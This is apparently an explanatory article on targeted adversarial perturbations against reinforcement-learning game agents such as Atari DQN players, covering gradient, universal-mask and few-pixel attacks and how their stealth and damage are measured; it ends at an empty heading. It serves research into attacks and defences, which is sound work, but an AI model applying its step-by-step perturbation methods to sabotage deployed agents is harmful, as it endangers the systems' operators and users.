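# Targeted adversarial examples against game-playing agents, and how the stealth and effectiveness of such attacks are measured

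## Game-playing agents and attacks on what they observe

A targeted adversarial example against a game-playing agent is a small change to what the agent observes, computed to make it take an action the attacker has chosen. The agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, collects a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. Most experiments use games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, because the games need little computing power, differ a good deal from one another and keep a score. Researchers began publishing such attacks in 2017. They now score the attacks on stealthiness, meaning how hard an attack is to notice, and on effectiveness, meaning how far it achieves the attacker's goal, which is usually to make the agent lose points.

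### One step of Pong

Pong is table tennis with two paddles and a ball. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so the agent's final margin lies between −21 and 21. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the usual way to have a neural network play Pong in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained one network design, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), on seven Atari games from the screen image alone.

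The emulator produces a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, 60 times a second. A preprocessing routine turns the picture grey, then shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. It stacks the last four pictures it has kept, because a single picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving; the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the same reason. The resulting 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values pass through two layers of image filters and a layer of 256 units, and the output layer returns one number for each available action. The program picks the action with the largest number, and the emulator repeats it for a few frames (often four) before the program chooses again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a slightly larger version of this network with the same input.

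A DQN outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the future reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Other training algorithms, such as A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) and the closely related A2C, produce a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the agent can sample its move from those probabilities.

Some terms recur from here on. The state is the full internal condition of the game, which in Atari sits in the emulator's memory and never reaches the agent. The observation is what the agent does receive at one step, here the stack of four pictures. (Papers on attacks often write $s$ for both, and the formulas below use $s$ for the observation.) A policy is the rule that leads from an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one play of the game from start to end, and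 if it lasts $L$ steps, with reward $r_t$ at step $t$, the cumulative reward is

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_L .$$

In Pong, $r_t$ is 1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 at every other step, so $R$ is the final margin. Training algorithms usually give later rewards less weight, but attack papers normally report the unweighted sum.

Attackers often want probabilities even from a DQN, and the softmax function supplies them:

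$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}} .$$

Suppose the Q-values for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0.5. With the temperature $T$ at 1, the probabilities are about 63, 23 and 14 percent. At $T = 0.5$ they are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The order of the actions never changes, but the gaps between their probabilities depend on $T$, which the attacker sets. The DQN agent always plays the action with the largest Q-value and does not use these probabilities.

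### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$, where $x$ is an ordinary input and $\delta$ is a small perturbation that makes a network give a wrong output. The idea comes from image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into an incorrect one. A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$, measured by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a budget on it limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few values.

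The choice of norm determines how far an attacker can concentrate a change on a few input values. If brightness values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 lets the attacker shift each of the 28,224 values by up to 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Shifting every value by 0.001 gives an L2 norm of 0.168. An attacker with that L2 budget could instead change a single value by 43 grey levels out of 255. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so the matching budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In one Pong example, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that the best use of an L1 budget was to paint a fake ball below the real one.

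Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim's network and can compute its gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each input value to move the output in a chosen direction, while a black-box attacker has neither. In the threat model of *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a black-box attacker can still play the game without interference, train a substitute agent on it, and use the substitute to prepare an attack on the victim. The substitute and the victim can be trained with different algorithms.

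### What the attacker may touch

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists five parts of a deep reinforcement learning system that attackers target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. The attacks discussed here alter only the observations, after training has ended and the network's weights are fixed.

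*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this threat model. At each step, the attacker may replace the observation with another from a permitted set, usually all observations within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The agent chooses its action from the altered observation, but the game continues from its true state, so adding a fake ball to the image doesn't move the real one. The attack can therefore lower the agent's score only by changing the actions it chooses.

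Later work uses nearly the same threat model. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to DreamerV3, a far more complex agent that learns to predict how a game will unfold. The attacker does not change the game, the reward or the network's weights. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) also considers only perturbations within $\varepsilon$ and excludes attacks that change the meaning of an image.

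A shift of 0.001 disappears when software rounds the picture to 8 bits, so this threat model requires an attacker who can change the numbers inside the agent's own program after any such rounding. Someone with that much access could perhaps overwrite the chosen action instead. Results at very small budgets are probably better read as measurements of the network's sensitivity than as simulations of a likely attack.

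### The every-step attack

This line of work began with Huang and colleagues, who trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with three algorithms: DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five agents and kept at most three, all of which scored within 80 percent of the maximum. They then perturbed every observation in the episode and averaged the cumulative reward over ten episodes. They computed each perturbation with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. A3C and TRPO output action probabilities, but for DQN they first applied a softmax at temperature 1 to the Q-values, because the rule of taking the largest Q-value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and so can't guide the perturbation.

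Huang and colleagues found that every game and training algorithm they tested was vulnerable. In many cases, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and at equal $\varepsilon$ the L1 attacks did the most damage. Black-box attacks also worked, but they were less effective when the attacker knew less. Perturbations computed on another agent trained with the same algorithm did more harm than those computed on an agent trained with a different one. The experiment was small, with only one trained agent for some pairings, such as Seaquest with A3C. The attacks were also untargeted, meaning that they pushed the network away from its best action without steering it toward a particular alternative.

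In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, whereas perturbations of 0.001 from the fast gradient sign method, injected at every frame, seriously harmed its performance. So the harm depended more on the direction of the perturbation than on its size.

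Later attacks lowered scores further. Zhang and colleagues used ten small gradient steps per observation, compared with Huang and colleagues' one, and kept the perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 1/255, a single grey level. Over 50 episodes, an ordinary DQN agent's average score on Pong fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible result. Its average fell from 34 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist.

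### Why one error rate is not enough

The effectiveness of an attack on an image classifier can largely be measured by the share of test images, each unrelated to the next, that the network gets wrong after the attacker perturbs them. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) pointed out two reasons this approach fails for game-playing agents.

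An agent's actions change what it observes next. If a paddle moves the wrong way, the agent has to continue from the wrong position, and errors can build up over the episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this build-up as the main contrast with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. But an error may also have no effect on the reward. In a Pong episode that Lin and colleagues use as an illustration, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball is close to the paddle, sends the paddle down instead of up, and the agent misses. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far away, does not reduce the reward. A changed action can also have the same effect as the original. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found that they have only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing.

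The attacker also chooses whether to perturb the observation at each of an episode's $L$ steps, which gives $2^L$ possible sets of attacked steps. In Kos and Song's experiments, attacking every tenth frame of a Pong episode took about 125 injections, which implies roughly 1,250 steps. The number of possible sets is then about $2^{1250}$, which has 377 digits. The test protocol in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) allows episodes of up to 27,000 steps, or half an hour of play. These counts cover only the timing of the attacks, not the choice of each perturbation. The attacker also cannot test the sets on a recorded game, because an attack at one step changes the observations at later steps.

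The every-step attack is one of these $2^L$ sets. Lin and colleagues called it the uniform attack, a name that later authors also gave to attacks spread evenly over an episode. Lin and colleagues objected that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be caught. This is a plausible assumption about detectors, but their experiments did not include a detector.

Attacks that are similar on one measure can differ widely on another. Kos and Song compared an attack on every tenth frame with one that struck only when the agent's own estimate of its future reward was high. The two injected about the same number of perturbations per episode, 125 and 120, but the first achieved little, while the second was very effective. In *ATS-O2A* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), two attacks with different timing rules both drove a DQN agent to a final score of −21 on Pong, but they differed in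 how often they struck and how often they succeeded.

Li and colleagues therefore used three measures together. Attack frequency is the share of an episode's steps at which the attacker perturbs the observation. Success rate is the share of attempted attacks that meet a stated definition of success, such as the agent taking the target action. Reward change is the cumulative reward the agent loses, as a share of the most it could have lost.

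For someone defending an agent, frequency shows how many altered observations a detector would have a chance to catch, success rate shows how easily attacks fool the network, and reward change measures the resulting harm. If the attack is weak, these figures can understate the agent's vulnerability. Guo and colleagues built an automated search for stronger attacks and ran it against DreamerV3 agents on 26 Atari games. The search reached 1.034 on their normalised scale of lost reward, compared with 0.497 for a baseline method, so testing with the baseline alone would have underestimated the damage by about half.

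Defenders also need common measures to judge whether a defence is worthwhile. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, say that most studies use their own code, budgets and metrics, so claims of robustness are hard to compare. They tested 192 combinations of attack and defence under one protocol, on a simulated moon landing and a simulated motorway. In both, the agent receives a short list of numbers instead of a picture. Averaging the last few observations worked well throughout. Some other common defences reduced the agent's reward more than the attacks they were meant to stop.

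## How a perturbation is built to produce a chosen action

Suppose a Pong agent is about to move its paddle up, and an attacker wants it to move down. Attackers have several rules for choosing such a target action. They then need a small change to the observation that makes the network rank that action highest.

### The targeted problem

On an observation $s$, the network gives each action $a$ a number $Z_a(s)$, called its action score here. In a DQN the action score is the Q-value. In a network that outputs probabilities, it is the number that enters the final softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stated the targeted problem for image classifiers, and it carries over to agents with actions in place of labels. For a target action $t$, the attacker looks for

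$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad Z_t(s+\delta) > Z_a(s+\delta)\ \text{ for every } a \neq t, \quad s+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition keeps all $n$ brightness values between black and white.

In Pong, which has six actions, a targeted attack must raise the target action's score above all five others, while an untargeted attack only needs any one of the other five actions to overtake the agent's current choice. The smallest targeted perturbation is therefore at least as large as the smallest untargeted one. Some targets also require larger perturbations than others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack needed an average change of 0.009 to reach the easiest wrong class, 0.013 for a random one and 0.019 for the hardest.

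Many attackers instead fix a budget $\varepsilon$ and look for a perturbation within it that makes the agent rank the target action highest. The three standard methods below all need gradients from the victim's network or a substitute.

### One step, and how it can miss

The fast gradient sign method works on a loss for the target action, $\ell_t(s) = -\ln \pi(t \mid s)$, which falls towards zero as the target's probability rises towards 1. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the observation and moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers it:

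$$\delta = -\varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_s\, \ell_t(s)\big).$$

The untargeted version, which Huang and colleagues used, instead raises the loss for the agent's top-ranked action. Both versions require one forward and one backward pass through the network. Both are guaranteed to keep the perturbation within the budget, but the targeted version doesn't guarantee that the agent takes the target action.

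Suppose an agent has three actions, up, stay and down, with scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0. The attacker wants the agent to choose down, which scores 2.0 less than up. If the gradient of this gap has an absolute value of 0.5 on each of 100 pixels and is zero elsewhere, a sign step shifts each of these pixels by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that shrinks the gap. Together, these small shifts reduce the gap by $100 \times 0.5 \times \varepsilon = 50\varepsilon$, so any $\varepsilon$ above 0.04 gives down a higher score than up. This calculation treats the network as linear over a short distance, which is only roughly true.

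Now let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05, which shrinks the gap by 2.5. Say up falls by 1.5, to 1.5, and down rises by 1.0, to 2.0. Down is now above up, but stay is highest at 2.5, so the agent stays where it is. The attack has changed the action, but not to the target action. A larger budget would help here, because down passes 2.5 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.075. But if the same step also raises stay by $25\varepsilon$, no step size in this direction will produce down, because down rises by only $20\varepsilon$.

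The gradient of the loss indicates when such misses are likely. With a softmax at temperature 1, it works out as

$$\nabla_s\, \ell_t = \sum_{a \neq t} \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla_s \big(Z_a - Z_t\big),$$

so the step pushes against each rival of the target in proportion to that rival's present probability. In the example, up has a probability of 57 percent and stay 35 percent, and the step acts on both gaps. At a temperature of 0.1, up would have more than 99 percent. The step would then act almost entirely on the gap between up and down, as in the calculation above, and stay could slip through.

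Carlini and Wagner tested the one-step method on ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and allowed any step size the method needed. It caused every image to be mislabeled, but it produced a randomly chosen label for only 2 percent of the images and the least likely label for none. Handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images have ten classes each, which is closer to the number of actions in an Atari game. The method produced a random label for 42 percent of the digits and 51 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, and the hardest label for at most 1 percent of either.

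In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) also found that one step was enough to stop an Atari agent from taking its preferred action, but too inaccurate to make it take a specific other action.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step with a small step size $\alpha$. After each step it clips every value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, an operation written $\Pi_\varepsilon$:

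$$s_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(s_k - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_s\, \ell_t(s_k)\big)\Big).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the fast gradient sign method as a one-step version of the same search. The paper's formula is untargeted and increases the loss for the correct label, whereas the formula above decreases the loss for the target.

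Recomputing the gradient at each step deals with the third action in the example. The first few steps lower the score of "up" and therefore its probability. "Stay" then carries most of the weight in the gradient, so later steps lower its score. If some perturbation within the budget satisfies all the inequalities, this process has a good chance of finding it. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on ImageNet, an iterative sign attack of this kind reached a randomly chosen label for 99 percent of images and the least likely label for 98 percent.

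The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, since each one needs its own forward and backward pass. The extra steps may not produce a good perturbation, because the loss has many separate low points and the search may end in a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their untargeted search from 100,000 random points around each of several handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, yet their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much stronger perturbation, but acknowledged that isolated stronger ones could exist. They did not test game-playing agents, so the evidence for those is indirect.

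### A search for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner returned to the original problem of finding the smallest perturbation. A condition such as "the target has the highest score" gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(s+\delta), \qquad f(x) = \max\!\Big(\max_{a \neq t} Z_a(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner maximum is the highest score among the other actions. In the example, $f$ starts at $3.0 - 1.0 = 2.0$. After the step that left up at 1.5, stay at 2.5 and down at 2.0, $f$ would be 0.5, and the optimiser would next reduce stay's lead over down. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty vanishes once the target's score equals the highest other score. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target to lead by that amount, which needs a larger perturbation.

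The constant $c$ sets how much weight the optimiser gives to reaching the target relative to keeping the perturbation small. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser barely changes the observation and never reaches the target, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest $c$ that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. Most searches got close to their best result within the first 1,000 steps of a round.

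The L-infinity norm needs a further adjustment because its gradient is nonzero only for the largest change to the input. When the optimiser reduces that change, another becomes the largest, and the search oscillates. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes were below it.

The method reached every target on all three image sets, and on ImageNet its L-infinity perturbations for the least likely label averaged 0.01, a third the size of those from the iterative sign attack. It also succeeded every time against networks trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to block attacks. Distillation made the networks' scores about 100 times larger, so the softmax probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, and attacks that computed gradients through them stalled. The penalty $f$ avoids this problem because it uses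 the scores from before the softmax.

The method may not find the smallest perturbation that works. An attacker with white-box access can confirm a success with one more forward pass, which proves that a perturbation of that size exists. A failed search doesn't show that none exists, because a longer or better search might find one. This applies to all three methods, so the success rates measured with them are lower bounds on how often an attack is possible.

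### Settings in the game experiments

Lin and colleagues chose the Carlini–Wagner method because it had broken several defences. They measured the perturbation's size with the L-infinity norm and stopped the optimiser once it fell below 0.007. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is just under two grey levels out of 255.

Li and colleagues used all three methods. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 for the one-step method. This is about 14 times the threshold used by Lin and colleagues, and about 25 grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. To save time, they limited projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner to 50 iterations each, and reported no perturbation budget for either.

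In their results, projected gradient descent scored higher than the one-step method in all 30 comparisons, which covered five games, two kinds of agent (DQN and A2C) and three rules for timing the attack. The score has a maximum of 1 and combines attack frequency, success rate and reward change. For example, against the DQN agent on Qbert, with the timing and target rules of Li and colleagues, projected gradient descent scored 0.947 and the one-step method scored 0.650.

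Carlini–Wagner beat the one-step method in only 16 of the 30, which is surprising for a method that never failed on images. Fifty iterations are probably too few for a search that originally used 10,000 for each value of $c$. "Carlini–Wagner" results in two papers can therefore come from searches of very different strength. The other two methods may also have used larger perturbations than the one-step method, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair to it.

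### One new frame or the whole stack

The formulas so far treat the stack of four pictures as a single block, but three of the four were already in the agent's memory before the current step. An attacker who computes the gradient for the whole block and adds the resulting perturbation therefore has to rewrite the three stored pictures.

Hussenot and colleagues objected that this assumes access to the agent's memory, which an attacker placed between the game and the agent would not have. They also objected that it can exceed the perturbation budget. Each picture stays in the stack for four decisions, so it can be perturbed four times, and its total change can reach $4\varepsilon$. They therefore altered only the newest picture, once, as it arrived.

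This restriction makes the attack harder. If the 100 sensitive pixels in the example are spread evenly over the four pictures, the attacker can use only 25 of them, and the step closes $12.5\varepsilon$ of the gap instead of $50\varepsilon$. Closing the full gap of 2.0 then takes an $\varepsilon$ above 0.16, four times as much as before. The three older pictures also still carry perturbations from earlier steps, which the attacker may have computed for other targets, and the new perturbation has to work alongside them.

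Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents and agents trained with Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, on four Atari games. They scaled their perturbation budgets so that $\varepsilon$ is measured in grey levels per pixel. Untargeted perturbations of about 0.2 grey levels were generally enough to reduce an agent's score to that of random play.

In the targeted test, the target at each step was the action that a trained Rainbow agent would have taken. On Space Invaders and HERO, iterative attacks with an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.5 raised the DQN agent's score almost to Rainbow's. The best scores came when more than 95 percent of the agent's actions matched the target. The targeted attack thus needed roughly seven times the perturbation budget of the untargeted one, but its aim was also harder, because matching an expert requires the right action nearly every time and reducing an agent to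 random play does not.

They also attacked a DQN with random weights, which had never learned to play, so all the skill came from the attacker. An $\varepsilon$ of 2.5 on Space Invaders and 5 on HERO raised its score to that of a trained DQN, and doubling $\varepsilon$ raised it to Rainbow's. These "helpful" attacks show that a targeted attack can succeed without lowering the cumulative reward.

### Perturbations computed in advance

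At 60 frames a second, a live attacker has about 16.7 milliseconds per frame. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that the DQN agent's own computation on Pong left 16.3 milliseconds of this. The one-step method was fast enough, taking 1.3 milliseconds against this agent and 2.1 against two others. At 1.3 milliseconds per step, about a dozen gradient steps would fit between two frames, while 50 steps would take around 65 milliseconds, or four frames. The full Carlini–Wagner search would take minutes.

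An attacker can avoid this limit by doing the work before the game. Hussenot and colleagues computed one fixed image, or mask, for each action, and later gave the method the name CopyCAT. To force an action, the attacker adds its mask to the newest picture, whatever that picture shows. For each action $a$, they searched for the mask $\eta$ that minimised the average of

$$-\ln \pi(a \mid \text{older pictures} + u,\ \text{newest picture} + \eta) \;+\; \lambda \|\eta\|_2^2$$

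over recorded play. The first term is the targeted loss from before. The second penalises large masks, with a small weight $\lambda$ in place of a fixed budget. The random noise $u$, of up to 50 grey levels, stands in for masks that the attacker will already have added to the older pictures, since nobody knows in advance which ones those will be.

The recordings covered 25 episodes played by the victim and 25 played by the attacker's own agent. A victim under attack starts to play like the attacker's agent and reaches situations it would not otherwise reach, so the masks have to work there too.

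In the test, a Rainbow agent again chose the target action at each step, and the attacker added the matching mask. More than 95 percent of the DQN agent's actions matched Rainbow's choice, and its score rose to Rainbow's level. Some of these actions would have matched without an attack, because two competent agents often make the same move, but the rise in score shows that the masks did control the DQN agent's play. During play, the attack requires only an addition and one forward pass through the attacker's own network.

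The drawback of these masks is that they can change some pixels a lot. One mask for Space Invaders changed its most affected pixel by 75 grey levels out of 255, although the root-mean-square change over the whole picture was only about 4. Hussenot and colleagues conceded that the masks are visible, but expected a human to play just as well with them.

Tekgul and colleagues computed untargeted universal perturbations, in which a single pattern has to change the agent's action on almost any observation. They recorded one episode and kept the observations on which the agent had a clear preference. Starting from an empty pattern, they went through these observations one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the action, they added the smallest perturbation that would change it, then trimmed the result to the budget. They stopped when the pattern worked on 95 percent of the observations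 or the search reached its iteration limit.

The attack has two versions: UAP-S uses a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the agent's stack of frames, and UAP-O uses the same pattern for every frame. Against the DQN agent on Pong, preparing UAP-S took 36 seconds on average and preparing UAP-O took 138. Adding the finished pattern during play took 0.027 milliseconds. The attacker perturbs each frame as it comes in and the agent stores the altered version, so the attacker doesn't need to rewrite the agent's memory.

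With an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, the universal perturbations destroyed the performance of agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, except for the PPO agent on Freeway. At smaller budgets, the one-step method, which computes a new perturbation for every observation, did the most damage. Universal perturbations are therefore faster but somewhat weaker at these budgets.

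Hussenot and colleagues had less success with a constant untargeted pattern under an L-infinity budget. It had little effect on their Rainbow agent in Space Invaders, even at 3 grey levels, although a pattern under an L2 budget worked well. The two experiments used different games, agents and methods, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

Universal perturbations also work on some robot controllers that learn by imitating demonstrations. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), a perturbation computed on a diffusion policy, one type of controller, cut that policy's success rate on the Can task to zero, compared with 99 percent under random noise. It also cut a simpler controller's success rate from 72 percent to 1 percent. On an easier task, Lift, the diffusion policy still succeeded 97 percent of the time.

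### A few pixels

All the attacks so far change many pixels slightly. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) instead changed between one and ten pixels but let each take any brightness from black to white. They worked without gradients because their attacker can only submit an observation to the network and read the action probabilities.

If $a^*$ is the action that the agent originally prefers, they looked for the pixels that maximise

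$$\max_{a \neq a^*} \pi(a \mid s+\delta) - \pi(a^* \mid s+\delta).$$

Once this is positive, another action ranks above $a^*$. The search used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a group of candidates and combines and varies them to make new ones. Each of the ten candidates in the group consisted of pixel positions and brightness changes. The search stopped at the first success or after 400 queries to the network. Starting from the solution for the previously attacked frame made the search much faster, and sometimes that solution worked again without any search.

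Qu and colleagues tested agents trained with four algorithms on six games, attacking only at steps where the agent was relatively sure of its action. On Breakout, changing one pixel out of 7,056 cut the score of all four agents by more than half. On Qbert, changing two pixels lowered a DQN agent's score from 10,000 to 0. In most games, changing four pixels was enough to defeat the agents almost completely. A one-pixel attack on only six frames of Breakout, about 1 percent of the episode, lowered the DQN agent's average score from 224 to 13.7.

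These attacks are untargeted. An attacker could target an action $t$ by maximising the difference between its probability and that of the most likely other action, $\pi(t \mid s+\delta) - \max_{a \neq t} \pi(a \mid s+\delta)$, but would probably need to change more pixels. In Carlini and Wagner's image experiments, where attacks also tried to change as few pixels as possible, producing the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10 required changing about 6 pixels, and the hardest required 24. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack changed 48 pixels, while targeting the least likely label required changing 5,200.

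### Comparing whole distributions

The loss $-\ln \pi(t \mid s)$ depends on the probability of a single action. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argued that such a loss is too narrow for agents that choose from a continuous range, such as a steering angle. If an attack makes one angle less likely, the agent can pick a neighbouring angle and drive almost as before.

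Their attack, DAPGD (distribution-aware projected gradient descent), keeps the many small clipped steps but changes what they maximise. It uses the Bhattacharyya distance between the agent's action probabilities before and after the perturbation,

$$J = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid s+\delta)\; \pi(a \mid s)}\; da .$$

The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. It is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$, so the gradient there is zero and the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the observation.

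Duan and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated racing car in three navigation tasks, with a budget of 0.1 on the car's sensor readings. The table gives the average reward per episode under attack, using the better result from 50 or 100 iterations for each iterative method. TPGD is the strongest of the seven earlier methods they tried.

| Task | No attack | One step | Projected gradient descent | TPGD | DAPGD |
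|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.1 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Duan and colleagues report that, on average, DAPGD lowered the reward by 18.67 percent more than the best earlier method. Most of that average comes from one task, Button, where the advantage over TPGD was about 45 percent. The advantage was only 6.5 percent on Goal, which was less than the variation between repeated experiments, and 5 percent on Circle.

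The gain over ordinary projected gradient descent is much clearer. On all three tasks, that method did less damage with 50 iterations than a single step did. Duan and colleagues attribute its weakness to the loss, which compares individual actions drawn at random from the agent's distribution and so gives the extra steps a poor direction.

DAPGD is an untargeted attack that pushes the agent away from its usual behaviour, but not towards any particular alternative. An attacker could reverse it and minimise the distance to a desired distribution, which might be useful for steering a car. In a game with a short list of actions, this would add nothing to the fast gradient sign method. If the desired distribution puts all its weight on one action $t$, the integral in the distance becomes a sum with a single term, $\sqrt{\pi(t \mid s+\delta)}$, and the distance is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \pi(t \mid s+\delta)$.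 This is half the loss that the fast gradient sign method already uses, so its gradient has the same sign.

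## Which action the attacker should force

Every targeted method above assumes that the attacker has already picked a target action. The choice matters because a perturbation can force the target action without reducing the agent's reward.

In the earlier Pong example, the agent's Q-values are 2 for up, 1 for stay and 0.5 for down. The second-best action, stay, is usually the easiest to force because its Q-value is closest to the best action's. Li and colleagues object that forcing the second-best action has little effect on the cumulative reward. In Pong it may have no effect, because some of the game's six actions are duplicates, so the second-best action can move the paddle the same way as the best one.

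Lin and colleagues forced the least preferred action, the one with the lowest probability. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) forced the action with the lowest Q-value. For a DQN these are the same action (down in this example), because the softmax that converts Q-values to probabilities preserves their order. The two actions can differ in agents that learn probabilities and values separately, and an A2C agent has no Q-values to rank.

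An attacker can also ignore the victim's own ranking of actions. Li and colleagues trained a second policy to lose the game and used its actions as targets. Lin and colleagues planned how to steer the agent to a chosen screen and took each target from that plan.

### The case for the lowest-ranked action

An attacker who wants an agent to lose points needs to force the action that loses the most. A well-trained agent prefers actions that bring more reward in the long run, so its least preferred action should lose the most reward. Lin and colleagues could identify that action from the network's output without a model of the game.

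If a DQN's Q-values are exactly right and the attacker strikes only once, the conclusion follows from the definition of a Q-value. Forcing the target $t$ and then leaving the agent alone costs it

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,t),$$

which is 1 for stay and 1.5 for down.

The reasoning is weaker for agents that output probabilities. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out well, but it does little to rank bad actions by how bad they are. If the probabilities are 98 percent for up, 1.5 percent for stay and 0.5 percent for down, the difference between the last two may be very weak evidence that down is worse than stay.

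Pattanaik and colleagues defined an attack as any perturbation that makes the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value, more likely. They criticised Huang and colleagues' loss, which lowers the probability of the best action, because the lost probability can go to any other action. Their own loss is $-\ln \pi(t \mid s)$, where $t$ is the worst action.

Pattanaik and colleagues compared the two losses on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on mountain car, where it drives an underpowered car up a hill. Their attack did more damage on both. But cart-pole has only two actions, left and right, so making one less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount. Any advantage on cart-pole must come from their search for the perturbation, which tried several step sizes along the gradient and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value.

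### When the agent's estimates are wrong

Pattanaik and colleagues assumed that the agent's Q-values are close to optimal. They noted that this is true in the limit for Q-learning with a table of values, but that nobody had proved it for deep networks in general.

An agent's value estimates are particularly doubtful for bad actions, because a trained agent seldom tries them. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, attacked three Pong agents that had made only 1 percent of their moves at random during the last 160 million of 200 million training frames. With six actions available, each was chosen at random about once in 600 decisions.

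Moderate errors in the estimated Q-values do the attacker limited harm. If every estimate is within $e$ of its true value, the action with the lowest estimate is at most $2e$ better for the agent than the truly worst action. With errors of up to 0.2 points, the attacker gives up at most 0.4 points. Large errors can put a good move at the bottom of the ranking.

Errors in the Q-function matter more when the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, because the attacker then follows the function's slope. Zhang and colleagues found that a Q-function can drop sharply after a small shift in the action even though the true value hardly changes, which sends the attack in a poor direction. They therefore trained a separate, more stable Q-function for the attacker, a method they called Robust SARSA.

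Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) later ran this attack on four simulated walking robots in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. On all four, it lowered the reward more than an attack that moved the agent as far as possible from its usual behaviour. On the four-legged Ant, it cut the average reward from 5,687 to 268, while the other attack cut it to 1,759. Estimated values can therefore be a good way to choose targets, at least when the attacker estimates them carefully.

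### When the worst action is the wrong target

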